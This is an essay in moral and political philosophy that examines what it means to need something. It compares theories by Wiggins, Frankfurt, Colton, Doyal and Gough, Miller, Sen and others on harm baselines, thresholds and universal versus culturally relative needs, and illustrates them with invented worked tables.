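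Wiggins calls a need *vital* if it is bad, entrenched and scarcely substitutable. A vital need does not have to be urgent. For example, a town with full reservoirs has a vital need for clean water next year. He thought vital needs could outweigh a larger total of lesser benefits to other people, as in his objection to the London motorways.

### Needs that depend on desires

Harry Frankfurt sorts needs by whether they depend on what a person wants. His article "Necessity and Desire" (1984) examines the common belief that meeting one person's need should take precedence over satisfying another's desire. He distinguishes three classes of need, which we can illustrate as follows:

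- A *free volitional need* depends on a desire that the person could give up. A man who has decided to finish a crossword may need a dictionary.
- A *constrained volitional need* depends on a desire that she cannot help having. A mother who cannot stop wanting to know what became of her missing son needs news of him.
- A *non-volitional need* does not depend on a desire at all. A diabetic needs insulin, whatever she wants.

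Frankfurt thinks the first class has no moral force beyond that of the desire. If the dictionary took precedence because the man needs it, people could strengthen the case for satisfying almost any desire by mentioning the means to it. His need also lacks the force of the mother's and the diabetic's, because he can avoid any loss by giving up the crossword, while they cannot escape harm by changing their minds.

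This division differs from Wiggins's, since the mother's volitional need may be vital, while the non-volitional need for a painkiller seldom is. *Basic needs in normative contexts* notes that need theorists use "vital", "non-volitional", "fundamental" and several other labels for related but different classes of need, which makes their views hard to compare. It also says that most writers reserve "basic" for needs whose neglect does serious harm, which may fall well short of death.

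The constrained class allows desires to create needs with moral force, and this may seem too generous. Suppose a man has indulged himself for so long that he is now miserable without fine claret. We cannot dismiss his need just because he brought it on himself, since a need can have moral force even if a choice led to it. McLeod mentions a skier who breaks some bones. His choice to ski does not reduce his need for medical treatment. A better reply is that the drinker's misery is probably less bad than it looks, and that he could escape it without claret. This reply relies on Wiggins's grading, since we cannot judge how much the man's need matters just from the fact that he cannot help his desire.

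Needs don't always come before luxuries, either. Colton imagines a god who can make one person's good year blissful, but only by letting a stranger's migraine last another five minutes. The stranger needs relief and the other person doesn't need bliss, but perhaps the god ought to do it anyway. Frankfurt's principle of precedence is more plausible if we apply it only to needs that are serious enough.

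### Worse off than what?

Both men rely on a prior idea of harm. We usually judge that people have been harmed by comparing their condition with a baseline, and Fletcher considers three. The first is a fixed minimum that is the same for everyone, such as the level at which a person can still act as an agent. The second is the person's present level of well-being, so that any fall counts as harm. The third is a point some way below the present level, so that only a serious drop counts.

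His test case for the fixed minimum is Flourishing Felipe, who has a very good life until he falls ill. Without a transplant, he will have much less enjoyment, be in moderate pain for long periods and be less able to pursue his projects. But the illness will not kill him or prevent him from acting as an agent, and he will stay above any plausible minimum. Felipe says "I need a transplant", and it would be strange to tell him that he doesn't.

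Defenders of a fixed minimum could raise it until Felipe's life with the illness falls below it. But we could then describe someone whose life is better than Felipe's and who stands to lose just as much. Fletcher therefore asks these defenders to explain why the minimum should be where they put it.

The table compares the three baselines in Felipe's case and two others. The numbers are invented ratings of each person's quality of life out of 100, with the minimum at 40. A drop of at least 30 points counts as serious.

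| What the person might need | Present level | Without it | With it | Fixed minimum | Present level as baseline | Serious drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felipe's transplant | 90 | 55 | 90 | no need | need | need |
| a painkiller for a headache that is coming on | 70 | 60 | 70 | no need | need | no need |
| treatment for lifelong pain | 20 | 20 | 60 | need | no need | no need |

The serious-drop view gives the right answer about Felipe, but only because his illness is bad enough. If it caused a drop of 29 points instead of 35, the view would imply that he doesn't need a transplant. Fletcher also asks what makes a harm serious. Someone who wants to base morality on need can't answer that serious harms are the ones we ought to prevent, because that would make the argument circular.

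Requiring serious harm is attractive mainly because of what it implies about other people's obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which only extreme needs, with life or serious bodily harm at stake, can create obligations between strangers, while a need for love or moral support concerns only those already connected to the person. This may well be right, but it is a view about who must help, and a lonely man needs company even if no stranger has to provide it.

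Fletcher thinks the present-level view, on which people need whatever they must have to avoid any harm, is the most plausible of the three, though he doesn't claim to have assessed it fully. It handles Felipe and the headache well, but has difficulty with the third row of the table, the person who has always been in pain. She does not fall below her present level if the pain continues, yet hardly anyone needs treatment more. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi discuss two cases from the philosopher Unruh that raise the same problem for theories of harm. In one, a patient is born with a painful condition. In the other, somebody stops an ambulance from reaching an injured man, who then stays as badly off as he already was.

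According to Colton, Frankfurt answers that a bad condition does more harm the longer it continues, so a patient in constant pain becomes cumulatively worse off even if no day is worse than the one before. A cure would stop the harm from growing. Colton objects that we also have to explain needs for things that only partly relieve a bad condition or slow its worsening.

Perhaps we should instead compare the patient's life without treatment to the life she would have with it. By that comparison, she clearly loses by going without. But a comfortable man also loses by not winning the lottery, and we don't want to say that he has been harmed or that he needs to win. If every missed benefit is a harm, everyone needs every luxury that would do them some good.

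Appealing to harm narrows the dispute over standards but does not end it. Nobody can claim that avoiding harm is just one more private project, like owning the most expensive bathroom in the street. But people who agree on the word may still disagree about whom it applies to. Townsend and Joseph could both say that a family is poor if it lacks what it needs to avoid harm, but disagree about whether missing the customary pleasures of its neighbours harms it. Wiggins recognises this in a passage that McLeod quotes, where he says that judgements of harm refer to an idea of well-being or flourishing, and that claims of absolute need contain this hidden variable. We still have to decide which idea of well-being or flourishing to use.

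### Colton's two analyses

Colton combines a threshold with a comparison of what would happen with and without the thing needed. He thinks Wiggins was roughly right to connect need with harm but chose the wrong kind of requirement. In one of Colton's cases, a bomb will explode tomorrow unless someone turns a key by noon, but the key is too far away to arrive in time. Wiggins can count turning the key as a need only if some of the futures he considers include it, even though it is out of reach. But a future in which the bomb malfunctions is just as conceivable, and in that future nobody is harmed even though nobody turns the key, so turning the key is not a need on Wiggins's account.

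Another traveller is stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. She needs warm clothes; she also needs a large campfire, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. But none of these is present in every future in which she escapes harm, so on Wiggins's definition she needs only something more general, "something that will keep her warm or take her to safety". Wiggins's account also has trouble with worthwhile sacrifices. Someone with a painful dental appointment tomorrow will be free of harm tomorrow only if he skips it, so on this account he needs to skip it.

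Colton avoids these results by asking how a person's life would go if she had X, and how it would go if she did not, with the past up to about that point held fixed. His first analysis ignores risk. It says that A needs X if and only if, without X, A's life from now on

1. would be unsatisfactory for some stretch of time, and worse on average during that stretch than it would be with X; and
2. would be worse in total than it would be with X.

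Formally, let q(T, X) be the average quality of A's life over a period T if A has X, and q(T, not-X) the average if A does not. Let Q(X) and Q(not-X) be the corresponding totals for the rest of A's life, and let s be the satisfactory level. Then A needs X if and only if Q(not-X) is below Q(X) and, for some T, q(T, not-X) is below both s and q(T, X).

The table applies the conditions to four cases. The numbers are again invented, with s set at 50. For simplicity, each life has only two equal stretches left, today and later, so its total is the sum of the two.

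| X | With X: today, later | Without X: today, later | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Does A need X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a painkiller for a bad headache | 40, 70 | 20, 70 | met | met | yes |
| skipping the dentist | 60, 30 | 30, 70 | met | not met | no |
| refusing cash to take a later flight | 60, 60 | 40, 90 | met | not met | no |
| a better hotel room | 90, 70 | 70, 70 | not met | met | no |

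The painkiller counts even though it leaves the person below the satisfactory level, because Colton does not require it to solve the whole problem. The passenger who accepts the cash shows why the second condition concerns total quality of life and not just the amount of unsatisfactory time. She accepts a tedious afternoon at the airport in exchange for a luxury, which can be worthwhile even though the luxury relieves no other misery.

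The analysis also differs from much ordinary talk about means. If a man needs a hammer and a nail to mend a chair, we would usually say that he needs a nail. Colton denies this if no hammer is available, because having a nail would then make no difference. He supports this with the example of a passenger on a plane that is about to crash. The crash will seriously injure her but not kill her. She needs to put on a parachute and jump, but if there are no parachutes on board, it would be disastrous to conclude that she needs to jump.

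On this analysis, Felipe needs his transplant if his long periods of pain would be unsatisfactory, even if his life as a whole remained well above any minimum. The analysis also treats lifelong pain correctly, since it does not require the patient to fall below her present level. But the first condition is easy to meet, because it concerns only *some* stretch of time. If a child sulks for ten minutes without a second ice cream, those minutes are worse and perhaps unsatisfactory, and the analysis implies that she needs the ice cream unless it does her any harm. Colton could accept this and add that the need is trivial, but he would then have to rely, like Frankfurt, on some measure of how bad a need is.

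His second analysis covers risk. Vaccines, helmets and seatbelts protect people from things that may never happen, so we cannot say that someone will come to harm without them. Colton therefore replaces the quality of a person's life with its *expected* quality, which is the sum of each possible quality multiplied by its probability. He imagines a different bomb, which has a 70 per cent chance of going off soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day away from the bomb has a quality of 70, and that a day near it has a quality of 10 if it explodes and 70 if it doesn't. The expected quality of a day near it is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28, which is below both 50 and 70. If the total expected quality of the person's life is also lower near the bomb, the person needs to stay away, even though they might have been fine.

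Colton adds that if X lies in the future, it must now be highly probable that these conditions will hold when the time for X comes. For example, someone whose friend is getting married next week now needs to attend the wedding. He did not need to last year if the marriage was unlikely then, and he will no longer need to if the couple call it off.

Colton mentions seatbelts but doesn't work through the example, and his conditions fit it less well than they fit the bomb. Suppose a driver without a belt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that would reduce the quality of her coming year from 70 to 10, and that a belt would prevent the injury. Her expected quality is 0.999 × 70 + 0.001 × 10 = 69.94 without the belt, and 70 with it. Both figures are far above 50, so the belt does not make her year less unsatisfactory.

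Colton could point to some other stretch of her life. He assigns a life a quality of 0 at times when the person does not exist, so a distant year that she will probably not live to see has a low expected quality. The belt raises that expected quality slightly, but this is hardly why she needs it. It would be more natural to average the amounts by which she may fall below the satisfactory level. Her expected shortfall for the coming year is 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 without the belt and 0 with it, so she needs the belt because it protects her from a bad year.

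Ignorance causes another difficulty for Colton's account, which uses objective chances. Someone who drinks one of two cups of water and then learns that one was poisoned will think she needs an antidote, even if she drank the safe cup and was never in danger. Colton replies that she needs it for her goal of improving her prospects as far as she can judge them. A toddler who drank from one of the cups would have no such goal, but a doctor who could not tell whether that cup was poisoned would still say that she needed the antidote. It seems better to allow that people sometimes judge needs by the evidence they have.

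All these calculations depend on s. Colton proposes that s is the level at which a life is going well in the ordinary sense, which is higher than "decent" or "okay". He observes that we ask about a friend's unmet needs when we hear that she is not doing well, and that we think children need whatever will help them to have good lives. These observations may show only what we hope for the people we care about. *Broad, subjective, relative* reports a survey in which non-philosophers also disagreed about whether avoiding harm is the mark of a basic need, and gave more support to flourishing than to avoiding serious harm.

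Colton does not insist on his own threshold, and allows s to be anything from merely getting by to "flourishing in bliss". His analyses explain how a need depends on the standard, but someone else has to supply the standard.

### What plants and animals need

Biology might supply it, since plants, many animals and newborn babies have needs without having aims, which was McLeod's main evidence for absolute needs.

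McLeod also uses a hunger striker to show how such a need can remain when a person rejects the standard. The striker knows that he will come to harm if he does not eat, and his protest makes sense partly because he knows this. If his need for food had disappeared along with his wish to be healthy, he would be giving up nothing he needed.

Absolute needs of this kind can differ from person to person. Some people need dialysis, and a pregnant woman needs a different diet from a middle-aged man with a heart condition. Absolute needs also have upper limits. Someone who needs to eat, for example, also needs not to overeat. This distinguishes them from the "primary goods" in John Rawls's theory of justice, such as income and liberty, which are useful whatever a person's aims and which people would rather have more of than less.

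McLeod divides biological needs by what depends on them. Organisms must satisfy their *existence needs* to survive, their *welfare needs* to avoid harm, and their *perfectionist needs* to flourish. He claims complete independence from values only for existence needs. Biologists can find out what keeps an organism alive without deciding whether its life is good. Identifying welfare needs requires some view of normal functioning. McLeod accepts that views of human health embody evaluative standards, and views of flourishing do so even more.

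A bonsai pine may live for centuries in a shallow pot. Botanists can discover how much water it needs to survive there, but whether it also needs room to reach its full height depends on what counts as doing well for a pine. The argument from plants and animals establishes needs for survival, but it establishes needs for health only if we add a judgement about healthy functioning. Even needs for survival depend on the period we have in mind. A smoker does not need to give up cigarettes to be alive next week, but he may need to give them up to reach eighty.

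McLeod and colleagues take the biological approach further by explaining harm in terms of need, rather than need in terms of harm. On their account, people harm a creature if they cause or prolong either damage that impairs its powers to meet its needs or conditions in its surroundings that interfere with those powers. A broken tooth harms a jaguar because the animal will hunt less well, but a purely cosmetic scar does not. Captivity in a zoo typically harms a jaguar because it cannot hunt there, even though it may eat more regularly than a wild one.

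This account doesn't require a baseline such as Felipe's present level, and it explains why stopping the ambulance harms the injured man: the delay prolongs damage that impairs his powers. But if need explains harm, we can't also use harm to identify the absolute needs. The three philosophers instead say that absolute needs are those a creature has no power to give up. The mother's need for news of her son also passes this test, although it depends on a desire.

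They again rely on evaluation when they say which powers count. They think zoos are worse for jaguars partly because the animals cannot exercise their most valuable powers, which ranks hunting above digestion. For human beings, they add two powers from Rawls's theory, the ability to make judgements about justice and to form a conception of a good life, neither of which is needed for survival. They acknowledge that values and social circumstances matter more as we move from the needs of organisms to those of persons and citizens.

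They also reply to Barry. In their view, an absolute need gets its importance from the being that has it (A), not from the end it serves (Y). This explains why a gardener may neglect the bindweed but not the child, though both need water to survive. But it cannot explain why the same child's need for water matters more than her need for a painkiller. The child is A in both claims, so the difference must lie in what will happen to her without each.

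## Can a theory of human needs supply a standard that everyone has reason to accept?

Going without water will kill the child, and nobody doubts that this would harm her. It is harder to say whether going without school would harm her, because that depends on what sort of life she ought to be able to lead. Three influential theories describe that life, and so propose what Y should be. David Braybrooke bases his account on the roles that adults usually occupy, Len Doyal and Ian Gough base theirs on what people must have to take part in any society, and David Miller bases his on what a person's own society regards as a decent life.

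### Braybrooke's four roles

In *Meeting Needs* (1987), the political philosopher David Braybrooke picks out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a person has a basic need for something if she could not carry out these roles without it. He arrived at his list partly by asking what the roles require and partly by collecting items that recur on other people's lists. It contains:

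- a life-supporting relation to the environment
- whatever keeps the body intact, including food, water, exercise and rest
- companionship
- education
- social acceptance and recognition
- sexual activity
- recreation
- freedom from harassment, including from constant fear

Braybrooke calls these *course-of-life* needs, because people in a society typically have them at some time in their lives, whatever their projects. An *adventitious* need, such as a beekeeper's need for a veil, comes only with a particular project.

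We can observe how well people fill their roles. If a man is so afraid of his neighbours that he cannot sleep, we can see, without deciding whether his life is a good one, that his work and his children suffer.

The weakest step in Braybrooke's argument is the choice of roles. A nun with no children or household of her own still needs food and companionship. Braybrooke can reply that she needs to be *able* to take up the roles, whether or not she does. But some people have disabilities so severe that no provision would enable them to be parents or workers, and they need food and companionship as much as anyone.

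What a role involves also varies. If citizens are only expected to obey and pay their taxes, they need very little education. Braybrooke accepts that his standard is partly conventional. Boss, in *Needs in political theory*, reads him as relying on "something like a consensus" in a given population at a given time. Someone who shares the consensus has a reason to accept the standard, but a woman who objects to what her society expects of mothers does not.

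### Health and autonomy

Doyal, a philosopher, and Gough, a scholar of social policy, wanted a standard that did not depend on any one society's roles. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, summarises the argument of their book, *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). In outline, it runs:

1. Needs are goals that everyone shares, because anyone who fails to reach them suffers serious harm.
2. Serious harm is a fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good. Feeling anxious or unhappy is not enough.
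3. People learn what they can do, and do it, among other people. Everyone therefore has an interest in taking part in some form of life without serious and arbitrary limits.
4. Nobody can take part without a living body and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Physical health and autonomy are therefore the basic needs.

A person is autonomous, in the modest sense used here, if she can form aims and beliefs, has enough confidence to act on them, and can take responsibility for what she does. Her autonomy depends on her mental health, on teachers who help her understand her culture, and on opportunities to do things that matter in it.

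Doyal and Gough use depression to answer the objection that cultures have different ideas of health. People in different parts of the world explain depression in incompatible ways, but sufferers everywhere report hopelessness, indecision and a lack of energy, which disable them in similar ways.

Doyal and Gough then move from the basic needs to things researchers can measure. People can nourish themselves on many cuisines, but every adequate diet supplies enough calories. They call such shared features "universal satisfier characteristics", or *intermediate needs*.

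| Level | What it contains | How Doyal and Gough support it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | taking part in a form of life without serious limits | philosophical argument |
| Basic needs | physical health and autonomy | philosophical argument |
| Intermediate needs, mainly for health | nutritious food and clean water; protective housing; a safe workplace; a safe physical environment; safe birth control and childbearing; appropriate health care | natural and social science, and people's own experience |
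| Intermediate needs, mainly for autonomy | a secure childhood; significant primary relationships; physical security; economic security; appropriate education | natural and social science, and people's own experience |
| Indicators | measures such as the calories a day available to a particular group | statistics |

An item is an intermediate need only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Sexual relationships fail this test, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. But Braybrooke's list includes sexual activity, so the choice of Y affects which things count as needs even when two theorists both start from what people must have to function in society.

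Much of the argument's appeal comes from how little people have to accept. A monk and a stockbroker disagree about what is worth doing, but neither can do what he values if he is too ill to get up or too confused to make a plan. This gives each a reason to want health and autonomy for himself, but not yet a reason to care about the other's.

Doyal and Gough try to derive this reason from the idea of duty. Every society imposes duties on its members, and it makes no sense to impose a duty on someone who cannot perform it, so a society must ensure that people have what they need to perform their duties. This is a good argument against a state that fines parents for keeping their children out of school but leaves them too poor to buy shoes. The argument is weaker for a newborn baby, who has no duties, and a society could also satisfy it by expecting very little of anyone.

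### How much health and autonomy?

Doyal and Gough set the standard for meeting basic needs above a bare minimum, and they describe two levels. People reach the *participation optimum* when they have the health and capacities to choose what part they will play in their own culture. They reach the *critical optimum* when they can also question that culture, work with others to change it or, if necessary, leave it. A woman in a strict religious village may be healthy, respected and good at everything her neighbours expect of her, and so reach the participation optimum. But if she cannot find out how other people live, she falls short of the critical optimum.

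The argument is weakest at this point. The village woman takes part in her form of life without obvious disablement, so we cannot derive a need for critical autonomy just from what participation requires. Des Gasper, who works on the ethics of development, accused Doyal and Gough of "over-reach" for this reason. He thought they had defended a narrow standard of avoiding serious harm and then used it to support a much broader idea of human flourishing. Gough calls the criticism "well taken", though he still thinks the distinction between the two levels of autonomy gives the broader standard a firmer basis than Gasper allows.

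Critical autonomy may well be worth having, and we need an idea like it to say what is wrong with a society whose members fit in only because they know of no alternative. But people who value obedience above questioning can accept everything Doyal and Gough say about health and still reject critical autonomy.

Doyal and Gough measured the critical optimum by the best overall results that any country had achieved, which in the late 1980s were Sweden's. For poorer countries they proposed a *constrained optimum*, the best result at a similar level of development, with Costa Rica as the model for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Gough admits that such a measure "hardly constitutes the independently-derived normative threshold with which we began".

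The philosopher Kate Soper objected that the rest of the world could not copy Sweden's use of energy. Gough answers that "ought" implies "can", so if the world can support only a lower standard, people will have to accept it. This is a sound point about obligations, but it does not show that people need less. Fletcher's dehydrated man still needs water when nobody can reach him, and a patient in a poor country needs the treatment that would save her even if no country as poor as hers provides it.

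For each intermediate need, Doyal and Gough propose a threshold called *minopt*, short for *minimum optimorum*. It is the smallest amount that produces the optimum level of health or autonomy. They assume that further improvements in housing, for instance, do less and less good until they do none.

Gough describes this relationship as asymptotic, but a strictly asymptotic curve has no point at which further gains stop. To use invented figures, suppose that a family living in one room falls 8 points short of the best possible health, and that each extra room halves the shortfall, to 4, 2 and then 1. Another room will always improve the family's health a little. Someone has to decide which shortfall is small enough to ignore, because housing research cannot determine this.

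### Decency and custom

Miller's standard, a minimally decent life, depends on what a person's society expects. Miller distinguishes *basic needs*, the conditions of a decent life in any society, from *societal needs*, the larger set of conditions for a decent life in a particular society. Miller counts food as a basic need, and literacy as a societal need in technologically advanced societies. A shepherd three centuries ago could live decently without being able to read, but his descendant today needs to read in order to fill in the forms for a pension.

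So only part of Miller's list is the same everywhere. He denies that this makes the rest less objective, and Adam Smith's account of necessaries in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) helps to explain why. Smith counted as necessaries both what people must have to stay alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even the poorest, to be without. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a day-labourer in most of eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom made leather shoes a necessary for both sexes in England and for neither in France. In Scotland, the poorest men needed them, but the poorest women could go barefoot without discredit.

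The custom could easily have been different, but while it lasts, a labourer without a shirt falls below the standard whether or not he minds. A researcher can establish this by checking whether the labourer owns a shirt and observing how his neighbours treat people without one. A standard can therefore be conventional even though whether someone meets it is a matter of fact.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes such cases differently. Gough quotes his view that poverty is absolute when we consider what people are able to do, but often relative when we consider the goods they require to do it. On this description, the labourer in England and the barefoot woman in Scotland both need to be able to appear in public without shame, but only he needs shoes to do so. Custom then belongs among the circumstances, C, and Y is the same for both of them. On Miller's description, custom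 helps to determine Y itself, but it is still a fact that the Englishman needs shoes.

We cannot learn from custom whether its demands deserve respect. A father may be unable to face his neighbours unless he pays for a wedding that will ruin him. In a caste society, people may see nothing indecent in a sweeper's daughter being unable to read. Miller must either accept such norms or judge them by a standard from outside the society, and this is the weakest point in his theory.

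Boss makes a similar objection to all theories that base needs on social norms. He thinks that the norms are arbitrary, that these theorists pay too little attention to where the norms come from, and that they cannot adequately explain why anyone is obliged to meet the resulting needs. Miller can reply that the basic needs limit what any society may call decent. But then only the universal part of his theory protects the sweeper's daughter, and only if it covers more than food. The societal part offers someone who rejects her society's norms little more than a report of what her neighbours think.

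### The cost of abstraction

In a review of Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need*, Soper (1993) explains why it is difficult for a theory of need to be both universal and useful. The more abstract a description of universal needs is, the fewer people will object to it, but the less it helps in deciding what to provide. Adding detail makes the description more useful to policy-makers, but also makes the theorist more likely to present one culture's idea of the good as an objective need.

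Soper's example is Aristotle, who said that some conditions are necessary because people cannot live, or attain the good, without them. Hardly anyone would disagree. But Soper suggests that if Aristotle had listed those conditions, he might well have distinguished the meat, wine and leisure that a male citizen "needed" from the "needs" of women and slaves.

She recognises that Doyal and Gough know about this dilemma and devised the intermediate needs to escape it. She also prefers their project to cultural relativism, the view that people can judge needs only by the standards of a particular culture, because relativism gives a respectable excuse to those who would rather ignore others' deprivation.

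Doyal (1993) replied to her later that year in the New Left Review, in *Thinking About Human Need*. He agrees that self-appointed experts have often used the word "need" to justify their power. But he asks those who reject universal needs why anyone should prefer a plural society to a dictatorship. They will presumably say that people flourish in a plural society. Doyal argues that their account of flourishing will be circular unless they have a universal theory of need.

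This is an effective reply to relativists who also condemn dictatorship, since they rely on some universal standard of their own. But Soper is not a relativist. She worries about how detailed the standard can become before people stop agreeing on it, and the argument about dictatorship doesn't settle that.

She objected more specifically that Doyal and Gough's list was "somewhat puritanical", and one point in dispute was its omission of a need for sexual relations. According to Boss, Doyal answered that this need was a particular form of one already on the list. That answer leaves the list unchanged, but a prison governor can no longer use it to decide whether to allow conjugal visits.

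The dilemma is more serious for some needs than for others. "Children need water that doesn't give them cholera" is specific enough to guide a government, and people of every culture have reason to accept it, so the intermediate needs offer at least a partial escape. But people who disagree about what children should learn can all accept that "children need an appropriate education", because they can interpret "appropriate" however they like. Doyal and Gough's theory works best where evidence about disease and injury can supply the detail, and worst where somebody has to decide what people are being educated for.

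### Boss's criticism

Boss thinks there is a more basic problem. Theorists who start from universal needs accept that these needs take different forms in different lives. For example, a diabetic needs insulin because she needs health and has diabetes. Boss calls facts such as her diabetes *specifiers*, and finds that need theorists also treat climate, occupation, religion and culture as specifiers. He argues that specifiers undermine both of the usual reasons for giving universal needs priority.

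Universal needs may have priority because they are inescapable. But a diabetic's need for insulin is inescapable only if her diabetes is too. If a person's culture is also to count as a specifier, it must be equally inescapable, and it may create further needs unrelated to the universal ones. Universal needs would then have no special claim to priority.

This argument works only against someone who thinks that inescapability is enough to make a need important. Boss himself mentions Frankfurt's example of an incurable condition that causes only an occasional trivial itch. The patient cannot escape her need for a soothing cream, but the need matters very little. Most theorists, including Doyal and Gough, also require that going without would cause serious harm. In the four-place form, diabetes belongs in C. It affects what the patient must have, but insulin is important to her because of what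 will happen to her health without it.

The other reason for giving priority to universal needs is that only meeting them protects people from serious harm. In reply, Boss imagines two children whose cultures have different ideas of an adequate education. Only the first child's culture includes music lessons, but going without them would have exactly the same effects on either child. The theorist has to say that only the first child needs the lessons. The second child, who supposedly does not need them, then suffers the same effects from going without them, and those effects count as serious harm in the first child's case.

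This objection is harder to answer because here culture affects the threshold itself. Theorists could avoid the problem by setting a single threshold for the whole world, but they would have to defend it to people who live by another. Boss concludes that they should stop looking for a basis for needs outside politics. His examples support the more limited conclusion that a universal list cannot by itself determine how much of each item is enough.

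### Needs and capabilities

Sen thought that people who assess poverty should talk about capabilities rather than needs. In the 1970s, many economists and officials concerned with poor countries adopted the "basic needs" approach. By the end of the 1980s, Sen's capability approach had largely displaced it. In his terms, a *functioning* is something a person does or achieves, such as being well nourished, and a *capability* is the real freedom to achieve it if she chooses. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well nourished but gives up the functioning, while someone who is starving has neither.

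Sen objected that needs are only means, usually material goods, and that they set a low target. He also thought that talking about needs presents people as passive recipients and neglects differences in what they can do with the same goods.

In *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, Fardell (2020) argues that a thing can be necessary as part of an end as well as a means to it. A string quartet needs a cellist because the cellist is part of the quartet. Similarly, if a good life must include friendship, then people need friendship, even though they don't pursue it for anything beyond that life. People can also need to do things, and need the freedom to do them.

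Fardell points out that Paul Streeten, a leading advocate of basic needs, had written of giving individuals opportunities for full development. But Fardell admits that basic needs programmes concentrated on material goods, so Sen's charge was fairer as a criticism of the practice than of the theory.

Needs can differ from person to person. A woman who digs ditches may need more food than a clerk to be equally well nourished.

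If Fardell is right about parts and wholes, Brandon was too quick to say that Bach belongs in the place of Y. People could need music as an essential part of a good life. But they would first have to agree that no life without music is good, which is much harder than agreeing that people need vitamins.

Capability theorists face the same difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the option of buying a sports car is a capability too, so somebody has to decide which capabilities are important. Sen introduced "basic capabilities" for this purpose but gave no definite list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten capabilities and claimed that they represent an "overlapping consensus", meaning that people with different religions and philosophies can accept them for political purposes, each for their own reasons. Gough doubts that anyone has shown this. Nussbaum revised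 her list after discussions in India, but she did not test it systematically against the values of poor people, and she acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on living in a good relationship with animals and nature.

The idea of capability makes agreement easier in one respect. A devout man who wants nothing to do with politics can accept a standard that guarantees everyone a vote, since he doesn't have to use his. Gough concedes that he and Doyal made too little of this distinction between having an option and using it, which would have helped them against the charge of paternalism. But the freedom to go without something is not always worth protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that engineers who bring clean water to a village have no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice.

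### Standard, threshold and weight

People may agree with a theory of needs because they accept its abstract standard, its threshold or the weight it gives needs relative to other ends. Someone who accepts one of these may not accept the others.

People largely agree on the abstract standard, and they have good reason to. Doyal and Gough acknowledge that they presuppose some consensus about what human beings are like when they are flourishing and unharmed. As evidence, they mention Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs, sex and ignorance keep people content. Readers who find that world awful must think that contentment is not enough. They may disagree about what is missing, but anyone who wants to accomplish anything has a reason to value health and a working mind, whatever else she values.

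A threshold is harder to justify to everyone. Two councillors who agree that people need shelter may disagree about whether a family of five has it in two rooms. The philosopher Roger Crisp uses a threshold to separate trivial needs from more serious ones. He gives extra weight to the needs of people who are worse off, but relieving enough headaches could still outweigh one person's kidney transplant, so he sets trivial needs aside until more serious ones have been dealt with. He admits that where to draw the line is the key question for a view like his. Doyal and Gough drew their line from Sweden's results, and Miller draws his from local expectations. In each case, people who accept the abstract standard could reasonably choose a different threshold.

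Even people who agree on a threshold may disagree about how much should be sacrificed to bring everyone up to it. On a strong view of priority, a state must not spend anything on other ends until it has met every basic need. *Basic needs in normative contexts* describes the "black hole" problem with this view, in which one patient's rare illness could use up millions that would otherwise pay for an art museum and make many people's lives much better. On a weaker view, basic needs usually come first, but not when meeting them would require too great a sacrifice, and people then have to decide how much sacrifice is too much.

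The philosopher James Griffin gives the example of a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which would benefit their health, or an extension to their library. They may agree that health is a need and that they are badly unfit, and still prefer the library. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead.

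## Once the standard is agreed, is it settled what is needed?

Suppose Griffin's scholars decide to put their health first after all, and agree on how fit they should become. It still doesn't follow that they need exercise equipment, because they could walk to work or join a swimming club. Even when nobody disputes the standard, a claim of need can be false because the thing said to be needed would not meet the standard, or because something else would meet it instead.

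When the standard is important, people easily overlook the question of whether the thing is necessary to meet it. The health economist Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, considers the claims that surgeons need manual dexterity and that a patient called Anthony needs open-heart surgery. We learn little by asking what these things are needed for, since the answers are "to be surgeons" and "to live". But new technology may allow surgeons to work well with less dexterity. And before anyone operates on Anthony, they ought to find out how likely the operation is to succeed, how likely it is to kill him, and what other treatments he could have. Culyer complains that people who make such claims assume the thing is necessary when they should be finding out whether it is.

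### When something else would do

Brandon's table lamp didn't work properly, and he said he needed a new bulb-holder to fix it. An electrician then fixed it by gluing up a crack, without using a new bulb-holder.

As Brandon recognised with his example of the match and the flame-thrower, many of the things people say they need are only inus conditions in Mackie's sense, each an essential part of one sufficient combination among several. If M stands for the match, T for the flame-thrower, O for oxygen and W for dry wood, then:

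> There is a fire if and only if (M and O and W) or (T and O and W) or …

A fire strictly requires oxygen, because every combination on the list includes it. The match is needed only for the one combination that includes it.

A match is an inus condition of a fire, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for it. This explains how people can sensibly say they need a match, but it can't be all they mean. A flame-thrower is an inus condition of the fire too, and a camper with a full box of matches does not need a flame-thrower. He needs a match only if the other ways of lighting the fire are out of reach or too absurd to consider. That depends on the circumstances, so he no longer needs a match once he finds a lighter in his pocket.

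Someone whose claim fails in this way can repair it by changing one of its parts. Brandon could have said he needed a new holder if nobody had any glue, which adds to C. He could have said he needed something to keep the bulb in place, which widens X, or that he wanted the lamp to have no damaged parts, which narrows Y. In that last case he did need a new holder, but someone who only wants a light to read by has no reason to care.

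In *Medical need and health need* (2023), the philosopher Ben Davies explains why medicine should not reserve the word "need" for things that have no substitute, even though doing so might avoid these complications. Norman Daniels and James Sabin had argued that health insurance should not normally cover shyness, partly because schools, families and religious groups can also help shy people. Davies points out that a school could turn shy people away for the same reason, since doctors can help them. If every institution reasoned like this, help with crippling shyness would not count as a need.

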